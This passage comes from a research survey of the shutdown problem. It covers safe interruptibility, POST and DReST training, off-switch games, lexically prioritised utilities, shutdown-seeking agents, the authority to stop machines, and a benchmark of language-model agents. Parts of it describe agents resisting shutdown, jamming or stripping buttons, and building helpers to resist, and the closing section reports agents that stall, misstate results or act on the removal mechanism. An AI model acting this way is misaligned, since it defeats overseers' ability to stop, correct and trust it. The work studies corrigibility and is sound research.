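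Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, but standard Sarsa is not. A modified Sarsa is also safely interruptible if its target uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. With either algorithm, the operator must leave some of the robot's visits uninterrupted, or it will never learn the value of a job at the north site. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) count safe interruptibility as one of only three proposals for the shutdown problem that have experimental support.

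The result depends on the interruption overriding the robot's action. If pressing the button instead puts the robot into an off state with no further reward, that state is part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account like any other state. If the robot earns reward only while it runs, a Q-learner that has tried jamming the button will learn that jamming is to its advantage, as it was for the five-level robot with a goal of staying active.

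Safe interruptibility also doesn't stop an agent that plans from avoiding interruptions. Even if the agent's estimates of what every job is worth are unbiased, it can use a model of the world to predict that the operator will walk toward the button at five o'clock and plan around it. Like the remedies for Ashby's ultrastable robot, safe interruptibility keeps past interruptions from shaping later behavior. It covers one way a robot comes to influence the command, and it gives the robot no reason to repair a broken button. But it barely interferes with the robot's work or self-maintenance, because the robot learns to do what it would have done without interruptions.

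### A gap between long runs and short ones

Thornley proposes that agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A *trajectory* is a whole course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a can-collecting robot of this kind prefers 5 cans to 3 in a two-step run, but has no preference between 5 cans in two steps and 20 cans in five steps.

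Preference here describes an agent's behavior. The agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

A POST agent has a *preferential gap* between a short run and a long one, which is different from valuing them equally. If the robot valued 5 cans in two steps exactly as much as 5 cans in five steps, adding a sixth can to the short run would make it prefer that run. With a preferential gap, adding a can to either run still leaves it without a preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's earlier theorem that useful agents with complete preferences will usually care whether the button goes down doesn't apply to it. POST also needs no correction term, because the gap remains when the robot's prospects change. Utility indifference relies on keeping two values equal, and since any such change can easily make them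 unequal, the correction has to be recalculated each time.

### From the gap to neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because capable agents in the real world hardly ever choose between runs of definite length. They choose between lotteries in which every length is possible. An early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it doesn't, but it is never certain or impossible. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that estimate, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept absurd bets against that length.

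Thornley adds a further condition to determine what an agent does with such lotteries. Under this condition, an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability among them. In his example, a wheel picks your flavor at an ice cream shop. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. An agent that lacks preferences between runs of different length therefore satisfies *Neutrality*, which means that it never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths.

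Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and could resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if it comes after two | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each run length. It gets more from allowing shutdown whether the run is short or long, so it always allows it rather than choosing at random.

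The argument holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent with less to put into its goal. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because resistance takes time or energy. Jamming the button uses one unit of the five-level robot's charge, so a neutral version would leave the button alone. POST does not make the robot stop when the signal arrives, so the designer has to build that in. Neutrality then gives the robot no reason to spend time or energy undoing it.

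Neutrality often leaves a choice open, for example when one action is better in short runs and another in long ones. With some further assumptions Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, by which the agent picks the option X with the highest sum

Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what the option yields if the run has length l, and u_l is the agent's utility for runs of that length. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Over runs of one and two steps the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It acts like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. The designer can set how much each length counts by adjusting the scales of the utilities.

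Thornley admits that the problem of managing the news recurs here. In his adaptation of the coin case, the agent can build a helper robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands well. This raises the average outcome of the long runs from 2.5 to about 3.3 and leaves the short runs at 2. The agent declines if the helper costs $1. By the same formula, it would pay up to about 42 cents, because the cost reduces the outcomes of both the long and short runs, while the gain of about 83 cents applies only to the long runs. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare and, because the agent will not pay extra to hide them, easy to notice. That hope is reasonable, but whether the agent passes the third of the five tests still depends on how much the helper costs.

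### Training with DReST

To produce such agents Thornley and his coauthors devised a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small world many times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a counts how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, in which there is usually more to collect. The factor in front penalizes repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has made ten short runs gets 0.59 times the normal reward for another short run and 1.69 times the normal reward for a long one. An agent with a memory could alternate, but one without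 a memory can vary the length of its runs only by choosing at random.

Two scores measure the outcome. The neutrality score of a policy is the entropy of its run lengths,

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),

which, with two lengths, is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a split of nine to one, and 0 for an agent that always picks the same length. The usefulness score is

Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

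where C is the value of the coins collected. It gives the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. The team proved that any policy that earns the most DReST reward has the maximum of both scores.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents in a single gridworld, a map of cells with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be neutral and useful, but it remained unclear whether they would behave the same way in new settings.

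Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Training | Usefulness on new worlds | Neutrality on new worlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents' higher usefulness was a surprise. The ordinary agents did better on the training worlds, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice keeps DReST agents from memorizing those worlds. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run the other 436 times. A model trained on the ordinary reward chose the long run every time.

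A model that chooses evenly between short and long runs in a puzzle may still interfere with its operator. Cullen and colleagues also gave the models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to keep them running longer, but would then collect less in a run of either length. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large drop, but under Neutrality the rate should be zero, and 47% is roughly what a model would score if it had learned to pick long or short runs at random with equal probability.

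*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later paper by the same team, reports more encouraging results on this point. The team trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on choices with definite outcomes, then tested them on 500 lotteries in which influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence the shutdown time fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. The share of prompts on which this was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. Choosing at random would have moved the average probabilities toward 50%, but both fell well below that.

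The remaining probability still matters if a model samples its answers. A model with a 30% chance of influencing its shutdown each time would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent choices. The two models also seem to have learned different things. When influence carried no penalty, Qwen chose it about half the time, as the theory predicts. Llama avoided it even when it would have improved the score for every length, which looks more like a general reluctance to influence the shutdown time than like Neutrality. An operator might well prefer that reluctance, but it isn't what the proofs describe.

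### The price in lost work

Thorstad illustrates POST's safety tax, the work it gives up, with a run that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 within two steps, but needs the longer run to also reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects both, for 6. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, so it averages (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Both have a usefulness score of 1, because each collects everything available in the runs it makes. If the distant coin is worth 400, the averages are 402 and 202. With two possible run lengths, the neutral agent always averages at least half as much as the ordinary agent, but there is no limit to the value it can give up.

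He compares the agent to a person who reasons that they'll be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail. The person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness, which would count all the coins.

Thornley's paper contains two answers, though neither addresses Thorstad by name. The first is that the tax evader makes a mistake because they prefer freedom to jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. That defends the agent's consistency, but the operator still loses the coins. The second, better answer is that the agent tosses a coin only in toy worlds where each option has a definite length. Real options all leave every length possible, so a neutral agent choosing among them does not randomize over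 how long to run, and it can invest for the long term, as it did for the $3.

But part of the objection still holds, because the threat of shutdown cannot deter an agent that ignores how likely shutdown is. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running on the next step. Stealing makes shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely, so the expected value is about $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down.

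Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but replies that the operator can switch the agent off and retrain it to care about theft, repeatedly if necessary. That works for mistakes that people survive and notice. The loss is also smaller than Thorstad's example suggests when the operator alone decides how long a run should be, because an operator who wants the distant coin can grant the robot five steps. POST is a serious drawback mainly in jobs where an agent should behave well partly so that it is allowed to keep running.

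### The button and the battery

POST does little to preserve the shutdown channel. Repairing a broken button takes effort and shifts probability toward shorter runs, so a neutral agent has no reason to do it. If stripping the button yields a part worth 0.1 in runs of every length, a neutral agent strips it, just as an agent with utility indifference would. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its off button because the site is convenient. He recommends having several independent ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

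A designer could also make the agent value a working shutdown button in runs of every length. POST allows this, but the agent would have to learn that value correctly, and POST was meant as a backstop in case the agent learns its values badly. POST does improve on utility indifference in one respect. The agent gives some weight to short runs, so if its goal covers what happens after it stops, it has a reason to make its heavy machinery stop safely too.

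A reply under the later write-up concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about successors. If building helpers is useful to the agent in runs of every length, the agent will build them. Thornley defends POST by arguing that an exact copy would also be neutral, and that making an altered one would require training that people could notice. But an agent with internet access might not need to train anything, because it could delegate the job to another model that was never neutral.

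A more basic worry is that the agent might not maintain itself. A flat battery stops a robot's work just as pressing the shutdown button does, so a robot that doesn't care how long it runs might not recharge. Thornley responds by counting only the receipt of a specific signal as shutdown. A run in which the battery dies at step 2 and the signal comes at step 5 then has the same length as a run in which the robot works until step 5, so the agent can prefer one to the other. In his example, a trash-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of being hit, or wait one step for the traffic to clear. Shutdown comes at step 5 either way. Crossing is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

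The five-level robot will also recharge under this definition, but only if long runs are given enough weight. Suppose it is at the worksite with charge 2, and the signal will come after either 3 steps or 30, with equal weight on both. If it works until its battery is flat, it does two jobs in either case, a total of 4. If it goes home to charge and then follows its five-step cycle, it does none in the short run and six in the long one, a total of 6, so it recharges. If the longer run were only 10 steps, recharging would allow at most three jobs, so the robot would work until its battery was flat. That may be sensible near the end of its shift, but not if it is expected back at work in the morning, so the designer has to choose the weights accordingly.

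Training has to use the same definition. If the simulator ends a run whenever the battery dies, DReST will count a dead battery as just another run length and reward the robot for letting its battery die about half the time.

Defining shutdown as a signal also has a drawback. A neutral robot may use resources to avoid being stopped in any other way, which lets it look after its battery. If an operator finds the button broken and unplugs the dock instead, the robot receives no signal and treats the loss of power as a hazard, like traffic. The designer could count a deliberate power cut as a shutdown too, but then the robot would have to tell an unplugged dock from a faulty one, and it would have a reason to fix only the faulty one.

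## Giving shutdown a positive weight: deference, strict priority and shutdown as a goal

Indifference removes a robot's reason to fight its off button, but gives it no reason to look after the button. A designer can go further and make the robot's score depend on how well it stops. *Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and *Human Control* analyzes, is a small step in this direction. The robot adds up how well its plan would do if nobody pressed the button and how well it would do if somebody did, ignoring its own influence on whether the button is pressed. Utility indifference canceled the loss from stripping the button for a part, but causal indifference counts that loss in full, so the robot leaves the button intact. For the same reason, it avoids building helpers that nobody can stop. It still has no reason to keep its operator properly informed.

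### Deferring because the person knows better

An agent that wants what its operator wants, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to defer to the operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants to maximize the person's utility but doesn't know whether the one action it is considering will help or harm. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

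Suppose the action is worth +1 with a probability of 0.6 and −1 with a probability of 0.4:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm, and that decision gives the robot useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could do good or harm.

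If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which is better than acting when e is below 0.4. More generally, a robot that gives an action probability p of being good, where p is more than half, prefers waiting to acting only when e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's own chance of being wrong, it defers only to people who are wrong less often than it is. A robot that is 99% sure will bypass anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for a person who is never wrong, and any chance of error makes acting better.

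This is a serious weakness in a safety measure. A robot that is certain and mistaken bypasses exactly the people who could correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference should sometimes lapse, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also suggest that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action worth U with probability

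1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where this e is the mathematical constant and β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, the person errs 27% of the time when the stakes are 1 but less than 1% of the time when they are 5. That is a reasonable model of carelessness, but a poor one of people who lack the knowledge to recognize a disaster.

Making the robot less certain helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too sure of itself won't defer to a person it considers irrational, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done. In practice, asking also takes time. If the delay lowers the payoff by 0.1 and the person errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.3 in the example above, which is still better than acting. If the delay lowers the payoff by 0.25, waiting is worse than acting.

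Sven Neth raised two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The first doubt has little force in the simplest version of the game, where the person never errs, because waiting then does at least as well as acting in every outcome. It has more force when the person is fallible, because waiting is then risky too and the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk. The second doubt is harder to answer, because a robot that assigns zero probability to its work being harmful will attribute every press of the button to human error.

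### When each side sees only part of the situation

Even an unerring person may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely:

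| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can judge only by the version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person stops it. On 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person lets it run. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational person bypasses the off switch half the time.

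An assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues nevertheless prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. A partial exchange of messages can also reduce deference. Waiting is a signal, since the person who gets a question in the file example can infer that the code is new, and a change in what either side knows can change the best use of that signal.

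A full report works much better. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would choose correctly in all four cases and the average would rise to 2. This favors agents that explain what they know before they ask, at least when the person can understand the explanation, though a very capable agent may know far more than it could report.

### Shutdown instructability

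In these games, the agent's opinion of the person determines whether it leaves its switch alone. *Human Control* instead sets conditions on what the agent and the person do. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it always obeys a stop request, the person is vigilant enough to make one when needed, and the agent is cautious enough that the expected result of stopping is at least 0, the neutral level.

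*Human Control* proves that such an agent leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level on average. Suppose continuing is worth 4 and stopping is worth 1 in half the situations, while continuing is worth −6 and stopping is worth −1 in the other half. Always stopping would average 0, which just satisfies caution. A vigilant person stops the agent in the bad situations, which raises the average to (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The average is never lower than it would be with always stopping, because the agent runs only when the person expects running to be at least as good as stopping.

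The property belongs to the robot and its operator together, so the same robot may have it with an attentive operator and lose it with a distracted one. *Human Control* compares it with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent stops whenever stopping would be better, with or without a command. A chatbot could satisfy this even if it manipulated its user into giving a distorted instruction, as long as it worked out what the user really wanted and disobeyed the instruction. But if the user's wishes changed and they simply wanted it to obey, they would be worse off than if it were switched off.

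That difference is a good argument for commands even when an agent guesses well. *Human Control* proves that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of *non-obstruction*, meaning the person does at least as well with the agent running as with it off, even if their preferences change, provided they stay vigilant. A single situation in which the person might fail to notice a problem breaks this guarantee, so a designer can aim for it but will rarely be able to certify it.

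### Why an ordinary reward for obedience can fail

A designer might reward the agent for obeying. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives an example of how this fails. In its toy world, an agent called the child gets a reward on each step for its own activity and a fixed reward for serving a request from its supervisor, the mother. The child can also switch the mother off, after which nobody interrupts it. It does so once the reward for serving a request falls below about 82% of its per-step reward for its own activity. To prevent this, the reward for serving requests would have to grow along with the child's other rewards.

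*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes more generally that if evading a stop command must never be permissible, obeying it has to be worth infinitely more than any task. No ordinary utility scale allows that, so the paper gives the command *lexical priority*. The agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

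Infinite weights are unnecessary if the task's value has an upper limit, because a large enough finite weight then always wins. Nayebi relies on this in a design with five separate scores, or "utility heads":

| Rank | Score | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval; −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | 0 if the action leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged; otherwise negative |
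| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true; otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Caution | 0 if the action leaves a set of other measures unchanged; otherwise negative |
| 5 | Task | The value of the work, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where the weights α fall from first to last and meet three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

Here c is the caution score of the mildest violation. If B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. The mildest violation of caution then lowers the total by 2.5 points, while the choice of task can change it by at most 2.

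Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves access to the switch unchanged, tells the truth, keeps its caution penalty as low as possible, and only then does the most valuable work. This holds whatever the person and the assistant can each see, and even if the person makes mistakes, so the design avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game. In the file example, the assistant would always wait, and it could also truthfully report the type of code, which would raise the average payoff to 2 without lowering any higher-priority score.

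In Nayebi's game, the agent is off as soon as either it or the operator chooses off, just as pressing the button cut the power in the five-level robot's world. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent wants to stop when told. The agent's values only determine whether it asks and whether it tampers. The operator also can't refuse one action and keep the agent running, so saying no to a job means switching the agent off.

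### How much error the design can take

Real agents learn their scores imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The Δs are safety margins that depend on how much slack the weights leave in the three conditions. The error ε is the agent's planning shortfall plus four times the largest error in its learned total score. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the bound is 3.2ε. If the planning shortfall and the largest score error are both 0.01, then ε is 0.05 and the chance of a violation is at most 16%. The total score in this example can vary by as much as 46 points, so an error of 0.01 is already very small.

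Nayebi's theorem for longer runs is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to be larger than

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

The margin for caution is always below α₄, and the other conditions make the sum in brackets larger than 4.5α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/9, which means γ must be below 0.1. Such an agent gives almost all its weight to the present step. If the five-level robot were at the worksite with charge 2 and γ near 0.1, working until its battery was flat would be worth about 1.1, and going home to charge would be worth about 0.001.

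The bound on violations also grows very quickly. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ⁹, which is more than a billion when γ is below 0.1. The theorem guarantees a net benefit to people only if the agent's worst safe round is at least as valuable as the best possible round. This holds only if every safe round is as valuable as the best possible one, and the permitted error is then zero. An agent with these five scores might still behave well over a long run, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

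The longer-run theorem also assumes that every system the agent creates inherits the five scores exactly. If an attacker can alter the scores, Nayebi's undecidability result applies, and no general method can determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. He proves that current methods of oversight, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, don't remove this limit. The alternatives are to restrict the kinds of agent people build, check a fixed number of steps at a time, or detect violations and respond to them.

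### Where self-maintenance would go

Nayebi's list has no score for keeping the agent itself in working order. The obvious choice is to let the task score cover self-maintenance, since a robot with a flat battery can't work. The robot must then ask before it recharges, as it must before every other action. Suppose waiting for a reply away from the dock uses 1 unit of charge. A robot that leaves the dock with charge 4 arrives at the worksite with 3. If it asks to work and then works, it has 1 left, which is too little to ask again and travel home. It can travel back and forth forever, but it can never do a job without running flat. A battery of 6 would allow one job per trip, but it is more practical for the operator to approve the whole five-step cycle in advance, including recharging, and keep the right to interrupt it.

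Putting self-maintenance above deference avoids the waiting but brings back the original problem. Suppose the robot is at the worksite with charge 2 when its operator tells it to stop. Because staying charged takes strict priority, the robot drives to the dock before obeying, however urgent the command. If being off counts as a failure of maintenance, it doesn't obey at all.

Nayebi mentions preserving the power supply as one possible measure within the caution score. The caution score ranks below deference and above the task, which seems right, but its formula doesn't suit a battery. It penalizes any change from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it penalizes recharging as well as working. Penalizing only losses of charge wouldn't be enough, because every job uses charge and the caution score outranks the task, so the robot would stay at its dock.

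A score based on the viability kernel works better. The robot could get 0 in any of its seven kernel states and −1 outside them, with this score ranked just above the task. Within the kernel, it could use charge freely for work, but it would never use up its charge to do one more job. It would still give up its charge and leave the kernel if an authorized command required it.

### Wanting to be switched off

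Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. To get useful work from it, its designers place obstacles between the agent and its off button, and remove them when it has done enough. They might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, so that the agent has to work for its shutdown. The goal also acts as a tripwire, because an agent that learns to hack the safe would switch itself off before using that skill on anything else.

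They also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some threshold. They add that an agent can't do anything more once it has shut down, whereas one that has made its thousand paperclips may go on checking and guarding them forever.

Conitzer suggests a version with a secondary goal, which the agent pursues if it can't reach the button. The agent sits inside two sandboxes, computer environments that limit what it can affect. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. He shows that developers would never create a dangerous system if, for every dangerous level of ability, four things were true:

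1. Some lower level is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system does leave, and presses the button immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions strong, and the last two may be the hardest to meet. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People may also come to rely on a system that runs for years before it finds a way out.

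A self-maintaining machine can shut down more simply by not recharging. The five-level robot could leave its dock with a full battery and run it flat in three jobs. To prevent this, the designer could count only a commanded shutdown as success. The robot would then keep itself charged to earn the command, but it would also have a reason to get the command sooner by other means.

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents for that reason. Suppose the robot values a commanded shutdown at 1, with a discount rate of 0.9. If it does good work, it is shut down on step 50, which is worth about 0.006. If it knocks over a shelf, it is shut down on step 2, which is worth 0.9. Goldstein and Robinson reply that misbehavior could lead to a slow shutdown instead, in which the agent immediately loses nearly all its computing power but isn't fully off until much later. If that took until step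 100, knocking over the shelf would be worth only 0.00003, so the robot would do its work. This works only for provocations that people can recognize. A robot that quietly does poor work until its owner gives up on it may still get a quick shutdown.

Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent that wants a temporary shutdown may set up defenses to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to. They expect fewer such problems from an agent that wants to stay off permanently. But people restart most of the machines they switch off. If the operator restarts the robot nine times out of ten, pressing the button gives it only a 10% chance of staying off. It could improve those odds by first wrecking its own motor controller, or by making sure that nobody is around to repair it.

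Goldstein and Robinson also concede that a shutdown-seeking agent might resist attempts to remove its goal, so it may not be corrigible in the broader sense. They suggest using such agents mainly while developers test their methods, and giving deployed systems other goals. Testing seems a better role for these agents than running a warehouse.

### Whose command counts

All these designs assume that the agent knows who is in charge. The off-switch game has one person, *Human Control* has one source of requests, and Nayebi's agent waits for "the human". A real robot may receive a stop signal from its operator, a thief, a short circuit or a visitor who leans on the button.

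Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person's decision from a random event such as a lightning strike. A press unrelated to whether the robot's action is good gives the robot no information, so it has no reason to wait for one. Suppose the operator never errs, but thieves and faults stop a fraction f of the robot's good actions. In the earlier example, waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − f), and the robot prefers acting once f is above two-thirds. With enough false alarms, a robot would therefore have a reason to disable its own switch, even though its operator's commands were no less reliable.

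An agent with strict priorities poses the opposite danger, since it may obey anybody. A digital signature helps, as it did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, but it proves only that the sender has the right key. A thief may have stolen the key, and an operator may sign the wrong command. A broken wire can't deliver a signed command, but a designer can handle this by letting the robot run only while it receives a valid signal, so that it stops if the wire breaks. The robot then needs the signal to operate, just as it needs charge, so it has a reason to protect the signal and perhaps to forge it.

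How sure the agent should be that a shutdown command is valid before obeying it depends on which mistake is worse. If ignoring a valid command does 100 times as much harm as obeying a false one, the agent should stop whenever the chance that the command is valid is above about 1%. If obeying a false command is 100 times worse, as it might be for a machine that ventilates a mine, the agent should stop only when that chance is above about 99%. An agent that makes this judgment itself can get it wrong, and if it has a reason to keep working, it may be biased towards treating commands to stop as false. If it can refuse commands from a thief, it can also refuse valid ones from its owner. For machines that can stop safely, it is usually better to let anyone stop them and restrict who can restart them.

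Escalators already work roughly like this, because anyone may press the red button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of interruption, uses them as the simplest of its four cases. In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. Stopping one train affects others on the line. An AI agent may be spread over several companies' models, tools and servers, so stopping it in one place may leave it running elsewhere, and it may also resist being stopped.

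Perez argues that a stop button isn't enough, because the law also has to settle who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Broad authority to stop a machine doesn't guarantee that people will use it promptly. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked somebody with the legal authority to order it, while cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means.

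Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists similar questions about a national or international off switch, including who should control it and how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from using it against other systems. *Human Control* suggests that control by a democratic process may be better than obedience to each user, though such a process could also produce inappropriate requests.

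People can also disagree about whether a command is valid when they know who sent it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued for a fair and transparent legal process and disputed the evidence of danger. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. A signature check would not have helped, because nobody doubted who had sent the order. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

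## What current AI agents do when they face shutdown

Most AI agents in use today are language models with tools. Their behavior comes from training on text and feedback, not from a constraint set or an explicit utility function, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the agents accept shutdown.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

The newest experiment is *SURVAIVAL*, the November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It counts resistance to restriction and retraining as self-preservation, as well as resistance to shutdown and replacement. In each scenario, a simulated person brings the agent a problem, and the agent discovers that the right solution would remove or restrict the agent itself. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and the report will lead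 to its removal.

Zhang and colleagues ran 142 scenarios on 15 models from six developers, for a total of 6,944 episodes. Another language model rated each episode for severity. An agent scored 0 if it promptly took the required step, 1 if it protested and then complied, 2 if it stalled or objected repeatedly, and 3 if it refused or defeated the outcome. A rule-based check of the agent's tool-use log then determined whether the step had happened.

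Agents scored 1 or more, which counts as self-preservation, in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half of these cases reached the highest severity, and in 70% the required outcome never happened. The behavior took four forms, and one case could show several:

| Form | What the agent does | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Argues, pleads or proposes alternatives that keep it running | 72% |
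| Delay | Stalls, or hands back a decision the person had delegated | 61% |
| Covert | Misstates results, or claims to have taken a step it didn't take | 36% |
| Intervention | Acts on the mechanism that would remove it | 19% |

Some of this behavior is much more worrying than the rest. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, much as the uncertain robot in the off-switch game waits for approval. Zhang and colleagues count handing it back as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, intervened in 46%, and blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten.

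An agent's statements often didn't match its actions. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have completed a step it hadn't taken. Researchers can't detect either failure if they only ask a model what it would do.

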